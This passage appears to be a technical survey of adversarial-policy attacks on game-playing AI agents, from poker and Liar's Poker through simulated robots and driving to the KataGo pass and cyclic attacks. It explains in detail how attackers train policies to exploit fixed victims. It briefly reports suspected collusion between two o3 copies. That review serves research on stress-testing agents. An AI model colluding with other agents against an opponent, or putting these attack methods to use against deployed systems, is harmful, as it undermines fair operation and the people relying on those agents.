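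The final score also doesn't measure how hard it was to learn to beat the victim. In Leduc poker, a policy that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a crude equilibrium approximation, stopped after seven iterations, has a nearly identical exploitability of 1.01. Timbers and colleagues found that the equilibrium approximation was harder for their attacker to learn to beat.

### Beating an agent and exploiting it

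An agent's losses to a strong opponent can also understate how exploitable it is. In Timbers and colleagues' Leduc poker experiments, a near-equilibrium player won an average of 0.72 per game against the A2C agent. An exact best response would have averaged $4.78 / 2 = 2.39$, so the near-equilibrium player won only 30% of what was possible.

In poker, as in rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play is not designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained an agent that uses the record of earlier hands to adapt to its opponent. In Leduc poker it won about 1 big blind per hand from a set of deliberately flawed players, twice as much as a similar agent trained only against versions of itself.

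A strategy built to exploit one opponent can lose to another. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) measures this trade-off exactly in Leduc poker. It computes a response to an opponent who follows a model of the victim half the time and plays freely the other half. Against one flawed player, this response gained 46% as much as the best response and was only 6% as exploitable.

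Li and Huang's agent also uses exact measurement as a safety check. Each time it builds a new strategy from its observations of an opponent, it computes the strategy's worst-case loss and discards the strategy if that loss exceeds a set limit. A wrong model of the opponent can still reduce the agent's winnings, but it cannot push its expected loss over the limit. The check requires a game small enough to compute the worst-case loss exactly, such as Leduc poker or Liar's Dice.

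### Cepheus, a policy open to everyone

Two-player limit hold'em, a game that people actually play, has a policy with almost nothing to exploit. Bowling and colleagues announced the program, Cepheus, in January 2015. An attacker would have excellent access to it, because they let the public play against it online and look up how it would act, according to the University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015).

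Cepheus learned by a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimisation. After each pass through the game, the algorithm records how much better each action would have done at each decision point, which is called its regret, and shifts the policy towards actions with positive regret. Bowling and colleagues report that 1,579 passes took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines, equivalent to about 900 years on a single processor core. They computed the exact best response and found an exploitability of 0.000986 big blinds per game. With a big blind of $10, a perfect adversary who knew the whole policy would gain about one cent per game.

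Even a lifetime of play might not reveal an edge that small. Bowling and colleagues imagine a perfect adversary who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million games. The adversary's expected profit is roughly 60,000 big blinds. But the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, which gives the total a standard deviation of about 39,000, so the adversary would still have more than a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially solved".

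Opening Cepheus to the public therefore cost its owners next to nothing in playing strength.

### Solly and Liar's Poker

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly by self-play for a reduced form of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Each player gets three hidden digits between 1 and 3 and bids on how often a digit appears in all the hands together, for example "four 2s". The next player has to bid higher or challenge. If all the other players challenge a bid, the bidder can raise it once or let the players count. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and loses one unit to each if it is wrong.

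Dewey and colleagues estimated how exploitable Solly was by freezing copies of it at different stages of training and training opponents against each copy. The opponents used deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the eventual reward of each action. Each network was small, with three layers of 64 units, and trained for a million steps in a single seat. In the three-player game, one opponent learned while two frozen copies of Solly filled the other seats.

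The opponents won about 1 unit per round against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 in each of the three seats against later versions. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2. In the two-player game, the trained opponent won 56% of 1,000 hands against the finished Solly. Elite human players won 52% of 100 hands, but that is too few hands to distinguish the result from an even match.

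Dewey and colleagues acknowledge that 0.25 is a lower bound on Solly's exploitability, and they give no exact figure for comparison. The decline from 1 to 0.25 could mean that Solly had become less exploitable, or that its remaining weaknesses had become too hard for a small network to find. A network with layers four times as wide won no more than the small one, which is some evidence against the second explanation. But it used the same learning algorithm, and a different kind of attacker might do better.

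With three players, the estimate also leaves out what two opponents might do together, and an equilibrium policy does not protect a player against that. Solly won 55% of its two-player hands against OpenAI's language model o3 but lost slightly when it faced two copies of o3 at once. Dewey and colleagues suspect a subtle form of collusion in which both copies bid in the same predictable way, so each one's bids gave the other useful information about its hand.

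## Attacks on simulated robots and game characters

Researchers train adversaries against simulated robots and count how often the adversaries win, because nobody can compute a best response when each player sets the forces in all its joints many times a second. Gleave and colleagues did this in 2019, and their method is the usual baseline for later attacks on simulated agents.

In all of this work, the attacker controls a player in the game and can change what the victim sees only through that player's actions. In other research, the attacker can also add noise to the victim's observations or override its actions, which in practice means breaking into the victim's sensors or software.

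### The original attack

Gleave and colleagues attacked eleven agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps and then released publicly. The agents play four games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. As a check, Gleave and colleagues also tried two opponents with no skill, one that moves at random and one that exerts no force.

| Game | The victim wins if | Victims | Wins for the unskilled opponents |
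|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | its humanoid runner reaches the finish line | 1 | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | its humanoid kicker scores a penalty | 3 | 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans | its humanoid is still standing when the other falls | 3 | under 1% |
| Sumo Ants | its four-legged robot is still standing when the other falls | 4 | under 1% |

(The kickers evidently miss quite often, since even a lifeless goalkeeper wins a good share of penalties.)

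Each agent observes the positions and speeds of its own joints, the contact forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints. So if the blocker in You Shall Not Pass never touches the runner, it can influence the runner only through the position of its own body.

Gleave and colleagues trained the adversaries with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. After each batch of games, PPO estimates the advantage $A$ of every action, which is how much better things went after that action than they usually go from the same situation. It then adjusts the weights to increase

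$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and "clip" keeps that ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. Once an action's probability has grown by 20%, the formula gives no credit for further growth in that update, so the policy changes gradually.

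The adversaries received a reward only at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Early in their training, the victims had also earned rewards during the game. Without these, nothing encouraged the adversaries to stand, run or block like an ordinary player.

Each adversary trained for about eight hours on four processor cores, completing 20 million steps, less than 3% of its victim's training. These figures slightly understate the computation the attack required, because Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries per victim, kept the best, and had used further runs to tune the training settings. Together, the five adversaries trained for 100 million steps, which is still less than 15% of any victim's training. The adversaries also had less to learn, since the most successful ones neither stood nor ran, while the victims had to learn both.

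In You Shall Not Pass, the best adversary won 86% of 1,000 games without ever standing up, while the ordinary blocker won 47%. A blocker that exerts no force presumably also ends up on the ground, but it almost never wins. The runner can therefore cope with an opponent that just lies on the ground, so the adversary must have found particular positions that make the runner fall. The adversaries in Kick and Defend never stood up either, and they did better than ordinary goalkeepers against the median victim.

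In Sumo Humans, a player who falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. It beat the first victim 88% of the time, because that victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversaries won 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed a rule in the attacker's favour, so that a player who falls before being touched loses instead of getting a draw.

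The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants, which Gleave and colleagues attribute to the ant's simpler body giving the adversary less to manipulate.

The 86% win rate comes from the best of five training runs. When Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) repeated the attack on the same runner eight times in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the adversaries won just over 50% of games on average, hardly more than the ordinary blocker. The higher figure still matters more to the runner's owner, because an attacker with a private copy of the victim can train many adversaries, test them all on that copy and use only the best one. The average is fairer for comparing methods, so the baseline for later attacks in this game is about 50%.

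### Changing the adversary's reward

PPO's formula does not refer to the victim, so the adversary finds the victim's weaknesses only if exploiting them happens to increase its own reward. In some games, it can earn plenty of reward without harming the victim.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, give the example of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. Developers often reward an agent during the game for things like resources collected and enemies killed, which makes training easier but means that one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. Guo and colleagues therefore trained an adversary to maximise

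$$V_\alpha(s) - V_\nu(s),$$

the difference between its own expected future reward and the victim's. In practice they computed the PPO formula twice, once with the adversary's advantages and once with the victim's, and subtracted the second from the first.

This attack requires the victim's reward at every step. Guo and colleagues consider this realistic because players can usually infer the reward from the game's result and visible statistics. The attacker doesn't need the victim's observations, because the adversary can learn to predict a fixed victim's reward from its own observations.

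In StarCraft II the new adversary won 98% of games, while one trained only to maximise its own reward won 31%. The difference reflects the choice of reward more than the value of knowing the victim's reward, because the weaker adversary spent its training collecting rewards that had little to do with winning. An attacker could also avoid that problem by rewarding only wins, as Gleave and colleagues did, though wins against a strong victim might be too rare to learn from. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical advantage in a strictly zero-sum game, because the victim's reward is just the adversary's with the sign reversed.

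The new objective also produced a different kind of attack in Sumo Ants, where the adversary learned to jump out of the arena. Guo and colleagues used a version of the rules in which a player who falls out without touching its opponent gets a draw. The new adversary won only 14% of games, compared with 9% for the old one, but it avoided defeat in about 88%, so roughly three games in four must have been draws.

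The way the rewards are calculated probably explains why only the new adversary learned this. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss is worth −1, and a draw gives both players −1. An adversary trained only on its own reward has no reason to prefer a draw to a loss. An adversary trained on the difference between its reward and the victim's gets 2 for a win, 0 for a draw and −2 for a loss, so it will settle for a draw against a victim it can't beat. This hurts the victim's owner, because an agent that used to win some of its games now wins hardly any. The weakness is in the rules as much as in the victim, and under the rules that Gleave and colleagues used, the same jump would have lost the game.

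Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model, GPT-4o, to design the adversary's reward function. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote four candidate functions, and the researchers briefly trained an adversary on each. GPT-4o then used the training records to choose the most effective candidate, which the next round built on.

They also added a second stage of training that concentrated on "critical states", the moments when a mistake hurts the victim's results most. To find these moments, they replaced some of the victim's actions with random ones and measured how far its results fell. In the second stage, the adversary earned extra reward, mainly at these moments, for making the victim act differently while changing what the victim saw as little as possible. As in the other attacks, the finished adversary only plays the game.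 But to train it, the attacker needs a copy of the victim whose actions can be overridden, so someone who can only play against the victim through a server could not use this method.

Jiang and colleagues tested the earlier methods alongside their own, on three of the MuJoCo games and on three driving tasks. These are the adversaries' success rates:

| Task | Own reward only (Gleave and colleagues) | Difference in rewards (Guo and colleagues) | Reward by language model | The same, plus critical states |
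|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| Merging onto a highway | 33% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Leaving a highway | 28% | 41% | 51% | 55% |
| Cutting in from a ramp | 27% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

The second stage improved results by 3 to 8 percentage points, whichever reward the adversary had started with. The choice of reward mattered more. In You Shall Not Pass, the result in the third column is 29 points higher than in the first.

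Some of that gain may come from ordinary skill. In Sumo Humans, the language model's reward includes points for standing upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, which are all useful in normal sumo. An adversary trained on it might simply become good at sumo, and its win rate against a single victim is not enough to tell whether it did. The adversary that wins by kneeling is a much clearer case of exploiting one victim.

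The attack may account for only part of the victims' failures in the driving tasks. In a separate test of the critical states, the same kinds of victim failed the three tasks 43%, 39% and 41% of the time when nobody interfered with their actions. If that test used ordinary traffic, the full attack raised the failure rate by only 13 to 17 percentage points.

### Seeing more of the victim

A better reward gives the adversary a better goal. An attacker can also try to learn more about the victim. It is easier to tell how much this extra access helps, because two groups varied the access and kept the rest of the attack the same.

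Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker can see what the victim observes and how it acts, but not its network. That is often realistic, because both players look at the same scene. From these records they trained two networks. One imitates the victim's policy, and the other predicts what the victim will observe next. They then added a term to the PPO formula:

$$\lVert \hat a_\nu - a_\nu \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat o_\nu - o_\nu \rVert_1 .$$

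Here $o_\nu$ and $a_\nu$ are the victim's actual next observation and action, and $\hat o_\nu$ and $\hat a_\nu$ are the networks' predictions of what they would have been if the adversary had followed its updated policy. The term is large when a small change in the victim's observation produces a large change in its action, so maximising it steers the adversary towards situations where the victim is this sensitive.

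Wu and colleagues gave this term more weight at moments when the victim's action depended more on the adversary's body. They estimated this dependence with a technique for explaining neural networks.

In You Shall Not Pass, these adversaries won about 60% of games on average, compared with about 50% for the method of Gleave and colleagues. They reached 50% in 11 million steps, while the older method took 20 million. In a simulated version of the video game Pong, they won about 100% of games, compared with 90% for the older method.

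The attacker in this comparison sees more, trains two extra networks and pursues a different objective, so the comparison alone cannot isolate the cause. In further tests by Wu and colleagues, the win rate fell back to about 50% when the new term had a constant weight, and to about 40% when the weights were random. The extra information and the extra term therefore helped only when the adversary also had a way of choosing when to use them.

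Wu and colleagues then replaced their imitation of the victim with the victim's real network, changing nothing else, and the win rates in both games stayed about the same. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives almost no protection from this attack if strangers can record what the agent sees and does, because an attacker can use those records to train an imitation that works just as well. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) also uses a model that imitates the victim when training the adversary.

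Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, ran the cleanest test of what an attacker gains from seeing inside the victim. They used Google Research Football, in which each agent directs a team of eleven players, and trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each. Against every victim they trained four kinds of adversary with the same algorithm. The only difference was the information that each adversary received at every step, on top of the state of the game:

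- nothing further;
- the victim's action probabilities and its own estimate of how well it is doing;
- the activity in the last layer of the victim's network from which it computes both of those;
- all of the above.

All three kinds of adversary with extra information learned faster and ended up stronger than the kind without it. The two that had access to the network's internal activity did best. After 5 million steps, they performed as well as the adversaries without extra information did after 50 million.

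This result need not contradict Wu and colleagues, who found that the real network helped an attacker no more than an imitation did, because the two experiments compare different things. Wu and colleagues' attacker had an imitation of the victim in both cases and used it only during training. In the football experiment, the adversary with no extra information had no model of the victim. An imitation trained from recorded games might have provided much of the same benefit there.

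The football adversaries also used their access to the victim during matches. Both teams act at the same moment, but the adversary saw the victim's action probabilities before choosing its own move. Casper and colleagues had penalised random play in the second half of the victims' training, so these probabilities probably came close to revealing the victim's next action. Part of the adversary's advantage may come from this preview, which would help even against a victim with no special weaknesses.

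To use the preview in a real match, the attacker must run a copy of the victim alongside the game and feed it the same observations the victim receives. The adversaries built by Gleave and colleagues need a copy of the victim only during training.

An attacker who holds the weights can usually run as many practice games as it can afford, so the tenfold saving mainly reduces the computing bill. The higher final strength is harder to get otherwise. Casper and colleagues point out that developers always have this kind of access to their own agents, while attackers often don't. A developer who keeps the weights private can therefore use the stronger method to look for flaws before anyone else does.

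### Seeing less of the game

The attackers described so far could see everything happening in the game. A real attacker might have short-range sensors or an obstructed view. *SUB-PLAY* tests how much a limited view matters, using two simple two-dimensional games in which the victims are a team of predators and the adversary controls their faster prey. In some tests, the adversary randomly fails to see some of the predators. In others, it can't see beyond a certain distance, or can't see anyone inside a forest.

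The attack trains a separate policy for each possible number of visible predators. Against three predators, it trains four policies, for seeing none, one, two or all three, and switches between these policies during the game.

Some of these cases come up rarely, which leaves their policies short of practice. If the adversary sees each of $N$ predators with probability $\mu$, it sees exactly $k$ of them a fraction

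$$\binom{N}{k}\mu^k(1-\mu)^{N-k}$$

of the time. With three predators and $\mu = 0.75$, it sees all three 42% of the time and none of them only 1.6% of the time. The attack therefore lets each policy learn from some of the experience that belongs to the others, with more sharing between similar cases and more for the policies that have little experience of their own.

On average, this reduced the predators' score, which combines how often they catch the prey and how often they collide with it, to 52% of its normal level when sightings failed at random, 56% with limited range and 59% with the forest. *SUB-PLAY* reports that these reductions were 32%, 27% and 50% larger, respectively, than those from victim-play, its name for training a single policy against a frozen victim as Gleave and colleagues did. For random failures, this means the score fell by roughly 48%, compared with roughly 36%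 under victim-play.

Both methods had the same view of the game, so these gains come from how the attack trains, not from better access. In one set of tests that kept the method the same and varied the adversary's view, the predators caught the prey in 49% of games when the adversary saw everything, 54% when it saw no predators, and only 40% when a quarter of the sightings were missing. *SUB-PLAY* suggests that hiding a little information simplifies the adversary's problem and so makes it easier to learn.

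The adversarial prey can do nearly as well when they can't see where the predators are. They train against predators whose policy never changes, so they can learn a way of moving that works against that policy. The trained prey tend to run to the edge of the map at full speed, in different directions, and mostly stay there.

Running away at full speed is a sensible plan for fast prey against any predator, so the experiment may partly measure good general play rather than an attack on these particular predators. The "normal level" in these results is the predators' score against prey that move in a straight line at constant speed and change direction at random after a collision, and such prey are easy to outperform. Prey trained by ordinary self-play are a better comparison. *SUB-PLAY* also outperformed them in nearly all of its tests, so some of its success probably comes from fitting the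 plan to these predators.

### Attacks from inside the team and from the sidelines

An adversary can be the victim's teammate rather than its opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack called Adversarial Minority Influence, in which the attacker controls one member of a cooperating team and uses it to steer its teammates into bad decisions.

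Peng and colleagues have two objections to attacks that turn one member of a team into a traitor. The attacker must first take over a team member, either by planting one or by hacking into one. And a team that loses a useful member will do worse anyway, so its failure doesn't prove that the traitor misled the others. In their own experiments, making one team member act at random was enough to cause many more failures. A fair test would therefore compare the trained traitor with one that acts at random, and count only the difference as the effect of the attack.

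Another reason to treat such results separately is that the minimax guarantee doesn't cover a team whose own member works against it. Even the best possible team might depend on all its members doing their jobs, so a bad result isn't necessarily evidence of a flaw.

Peng and colleagues used adversaries that belonged to neither side. In StarCraft II they were neutral units that took no part in the battle, and in a driving simulator they were other cars on the road. The attacker did not see the victims' observations, actions or rewards during the game, and learned only their final outcome.

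One result per game is very little to learn from, particularly when several adversaries have to work together. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a network with memory, $M$, to estimate from the adversaries' limited view $o_t$ how much each step contributed to the result. They trained it to make

$$\Big(R - \sum_t M(o_t)\Big)^2$$

as small as possible, where $R$ is large if the victims failed and zero if they succeeded. The estimates for the separate steps then add up to roughly the right total, and the adversaries can use them as rewards throughout the game.

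These are the victims' success rates with and without the attack:

| The victims' task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large walking machine against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

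A second experiment helps rule out, for some of the tasks, the possibility that the victims failed merely because extra units were present. They had learned to fight without bystanders, so any bystanders might have confused them. Peng and colleagues trained neutral adversaries in the same positions with a more traditional reward, the negative of the victims' own. In the battle between two teams of eight soldiers, these adversaries lowered the victims' success rate by only about 20 percentage points, while those trained with the new method lowered it by about 80. On the highway, the reductions were 25 and 90 points. If the presence of bystanders did most of the damage, the two kinds of adversary should have had similar effects.

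By the same check, the new reward made less difference elsewhere. In a harder battle, with six units against eight, both kinds of adversary lowered the success rate by about 90 percentage points. At the intersection, the reductions were 30 and 45 points, so most of the effect there did not depend on the new reward.

The two rewards also differ in the information they require. The attacker must know the victims' rewards to use the traditional one but only the final result to use the new one, so it did better with less information. Peng and colleagues suggest that the traditional reward did worse because the victims nearly always succeed early in training, so an adversary that receives the negative of their reward gets almost nothing but penalties and has little to guide it.

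Peng and colleagues found that adding adversaries generally did more damage, though a larger group of bystanders is also easier to notice. At the intersection, three hostile cars surrounded a single victim. Driving is not zero-sum, and three drivers willing to be late themselves can block even a perfect driver indefinitely. A failure there may therefore not indicate a flaw in the victim's policy, whereas a runner that falls over in front of a robot lying on the ground has clearly made a mistake.

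## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were not especially good at their games, so their flaws might have come from poor training. The best Go programs beat every human player, so attacking them tests whether enough skill makes an agent safe from adversarial policies.

Understanding the attacks requires only a few of Go's rules. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points beside the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes it from the board. A player can also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

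Computer Go mostly uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which John Tromp's *The game of Go* (2014) sets out. Players score one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection in their territory, meaning empty areas that touch only their colour. Empty areas that touch both colours count for neither player. In the KataGo experiments, White received 6.5 points in compensation.

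Human players decide which stones are dead before they score the game. Under the rules of the American Go Association, once both players have passed, they must try to agree on the status of every group still on the board. Stones that can't avoid capture are dead, and the players remove them without further play. A computer referee can't rely on such an agreement, so it scores the board more or less as it stands. Suppose Black surrounds an open area of 150 points with a single hopeless white stone in the middle. Human players would remove the stone and give Black the area. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, if Black passes without first capturing the stone, the empty points touch both colours and Black gets nothing for them.

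### AlphaZero and the order of opponents

Timbers and colleagues attacked AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi purely from self-play. They trained two versions of it for Go. One learned to predict the final result of each game, as the original program did, and the other learned to predict its own estimate 25 steps later. The second version won about 77% of the games between them.

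It was also easier to exploit. With 800 visits per move, the better player lost roughly 40% of its games to a trained attacker, and the weaker one lost roughly 20%. A developer who chose between them by playing them against each other would have released the more exploitable program. (A better attack might reverse the order.)

These attackers had trained against the 800-visit program from the start. Timbers and colleagues then tried a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult opponents. The attacker first trained against AlphaZero with one visit per move, then kept its network and moved on to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 visits. They report a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues cite the same graph but give 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits.

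Even the lower figure is well above 40%, and the attacker's algorithm was the same. This is relevant to the same method's failure to beat chess programs, which probably happened because the attacker never won a game to learn from. Training against an easier opponent first might have been enough for it to start learning.

The AlphaZero victim's strength is hard to determine because DeepMind never released the agent. From indirect comparisons, Wang and colleagues estimated that it played somewhere between the level of a top-300 human player and a slightly superhuman level. They chose KataGo as their own victim because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

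### How the attack on KataGo works

The main victim was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond about 128 search visits per move. With 512 visits, they estimate that its Elo rating is more than 600 points above the top human's, a gap that corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

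The attacker has gray-box access to KataGo. Wang and colleagues train the adversary with a method they call victim-play. The adversary trains much as KataGo did, but it plays its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from the positions where it was its own turn. If it also learned from KataGo's turns, it would learn to play like KataGo.

The adversary also needed a different search method. KataGo's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves, and an adversary that did the same would miss most traps. Suppose a move threatens to capture a large group, and the opponent can save the group by responding at once. An ordinary search soon finds the response and rejects the threatening move. But if the victim's policy head gives that response a probability of only 5%, the threat will usually work.

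Wang and colleagues therefore use what they call adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS. In the basic variant, A-MCTS-S, the search handles the victim's turns by drawing a move at random from the victim's policy head. On its own turns, it scores moves with the same formula as KataGo, except that the averages and counts leave out most positions where the victim is to move:

$$S^A(c) = \sum_{x} w(x), \qquad \bar V^A(c) = \frac{\sum_x w(x)\,\hat V(x)}{\sum_x w(x)}.$$

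The sums run over the positions $x$ at or below the move $c$ in the search tree, and $\hat V(x)$ is the estimated value of $x$. The weight $w(x)$ is 1 if the adversary is to move or the game is over, and 0 otherwise. The weights presumably exclude the victim's turns because the adversary's network has trained only on its own turns, so its estimates for the victim's turns would be unreliable.

A-MCTS-S models a victim that plays without search almost exactly. KataGo also averages its network's output over rotated and reflected copies of the board, but a variant that copies this did no better. A-MCTS-S underestimates a victim that does search, because the real victim will find some replies to which its policy head assigns low probability.

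The recursive variant, A-MCTS-R, takes more compute than A-MCTS-S because it runs the victim's own search at each of the victim's turns. Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries with A-MCTS-S and used A-MCTS-R to test how much a better model of the victim helps.

The adversary's network starts from random weights and at first loses almost every game. It can still learn something about Go from a lost game because KataGo's network design includes extra outputs that predict, for instance, which player will own each point at the end. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum of networks that KataGo's developers had published from its whole training history. The adversary began against an old, weak network and moved on to the next when it won more than half its games.

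The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in KataGo's, and uses about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position. In most of the tests, the adversary used 600 visits per move.

### Winning with a pass

The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search, and its first opponent was a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest network. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics chip. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took at least 15,881 such days, so the attack used about 0.13% as much computation.

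The adversary secures one corner of the board and scatters a few stones that look dead in areas KataGo controls. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for the empty areas that contain the adversary's stones.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its last move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. KataGo predicted that it would win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's value head estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, almost exactly the true rate. A neural network can therefore evaluate these positions correctly if it is trained on them.

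KataGo without search was also vulnerable to much cruder play. A program that made random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White, usually because of the 6.5-point bonus. The older network at the start of the curriculum lost every game to an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The trained adversary is a much better attack because it wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

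A small amount of search stopped the pass attack. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to an adversary using A-MCTS-S, and with 32 visits it was safe. Search helps quickly because once the program tries a pass followed by the opponent's pass, the game is over and it sees the actual result, a loss, rather than an estimate. With A-MCTS-R, which accounts for the victim's search, the adversary still won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

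### Whether the pass attack counts

Go players can reasonably object that KataGo was winning these games. By human custom the stray stones are dead, so a sensible human player might well have passed too. On this view, the adversary exploited a quirk of computer scoring.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Its developers varied the rules from game to game during training and gave the network the current rules as an input. The rule set used in the experiment was at least as common in training as any other. According to KataGo's creator, David Wu, it accounted for a few per cent of the training data, or as much as 20% if one includes rule sets whose differences hardly matter here. KataGo has optional features for playing by human customs, such as passing early when the game is nearly over, but these were switched off.

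The scoring was also slightly more lenient than the plain Tromp-Taylor rules, because the referee removed stray stones from any area whose surrounding groups were provably safe from capture. KataGo had an enormous lead and could have kept playing until its areas met that standard.

The reply shows that passing was a real mistake, because KataGo's network received the rules as an input and still put its chance of winning above 99.5% in games it was about to lose. But the objection is right that the mistake doesn't matter in practice to people who use KataGo for games scored by human custom, since KataGo would beat this adversary in those games.

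### A patch and a second attack

Wang and colleagues removed the flaw by changing KataGo's code so that it can pass only when it has no legal moves left outside territory that is provably its own. Patched games usually continue until every point on the board is settled, when KataGo's self-play rules end the game automatically. The patch hardly affected KataGo's strength. The patched version won 46% of games against the original, with or without search. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version.

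The patch created a new flaw. In a position called a seki, whichever player moves first lets the other capture. The right move is often to pass, which the patched KataGo isn't allowed to do. One adversary, initialized with the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up these positions repeatedly. It beat the patched program but lost to the original.

The main adversary against the patched version started from random weights, as before, and found a more serious weakness. Its 28-stage curriculum began with KataGo networks playing without search, from a very early one to the strongest. Later stages added search, raising the victim's visits in steps from 2 to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games in each of these stages to advance.

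An expert Go player on the team, Kellin Pelrine, studied how the adversary's play developed. At first it won only against the weakest network, with no strategy that he could identify. By about 220 million training steps, it had learned to surround a large group while leaving many of its own stones open to capture. This worked against the strongest network without search, but almost never when that network used 4,096 visits of search. Meanwhile, the adversary's results against the weakest network got worse. That network often made simple, unnecessary defensive captures, as human beginners do, and sometimes saved the large group by accident.

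From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly played by leading KataGo into building a ring-shaped group and then capturing the whole group. This became effective when KataGo used search only near the end of training, at about 500 million steps. Wang and colleagues call this version the cyclic adversary.

### A game against the cyclic adversary

In one typical game, KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary plays poorly from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, which a strong human player would probably agree with.

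At move 20, the adversary starts building a small corner group that any experienced player would call dead. Elsewhere it stays close to the edges and lets KataGo take the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps the adversary later. KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can apparently ignore several moves there safely.

At move 74, the adversary begins to use its "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounds the black stones around them, which come to form a ring between the small white group inside and the white stones outside. The ring has few liberties left, but KataGo's network badly misevaluates groups of this shape, and KataGo keeps playing elsewhere.

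Until move 189, Black could still save the ring and win by a huge margin. Pelrine writes that any human at KataGo's normal level would easily find the right move, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find it too. After the adversary plays move 189, Black can no longer save the ring. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black has no chance to recover.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of a game like this. It often falls sharply only one move before the capture, when the group has already been beyond saving for some time.

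The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so the result depends almost entirely on whether it captures the ring. In the sample games in *Cyclic attack*, published by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team work, the adversary beats KataGo with ten million visits by 89.5 to 167.5 points. It loses two of the games, by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the adversary had built the ring or something very close to one. In four, it could have captured the ring but played a different move, sometimes because it wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones, often with moves that would have made sense even if it had not detected the threat.

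### How far search protects KataGo

The cyclic adversary kept winning at search budgets that stopped the pass attack completely:

| Victim's visits per move | KataGo | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
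| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, the adversary beat the original program slightly more often than the patched one, even though it had never trained against the original. The patch therefore can't have made the attack possible.

The figures for one million and ten million visits come from only 50 games each, so they are rough, and the gap between them could be chance. KataGo also had to run 1,024 parallel search threads to reach ten million visits in a reasonable time, which makes it somewhat weaker than if it had examined the same number of positions one after another. But the fall from 97.3% to 72% is too large to be chance, so more search clearly makes the attack harder.

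Few users of Go programs could use this protection, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. The Go program ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many visits per move when it won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

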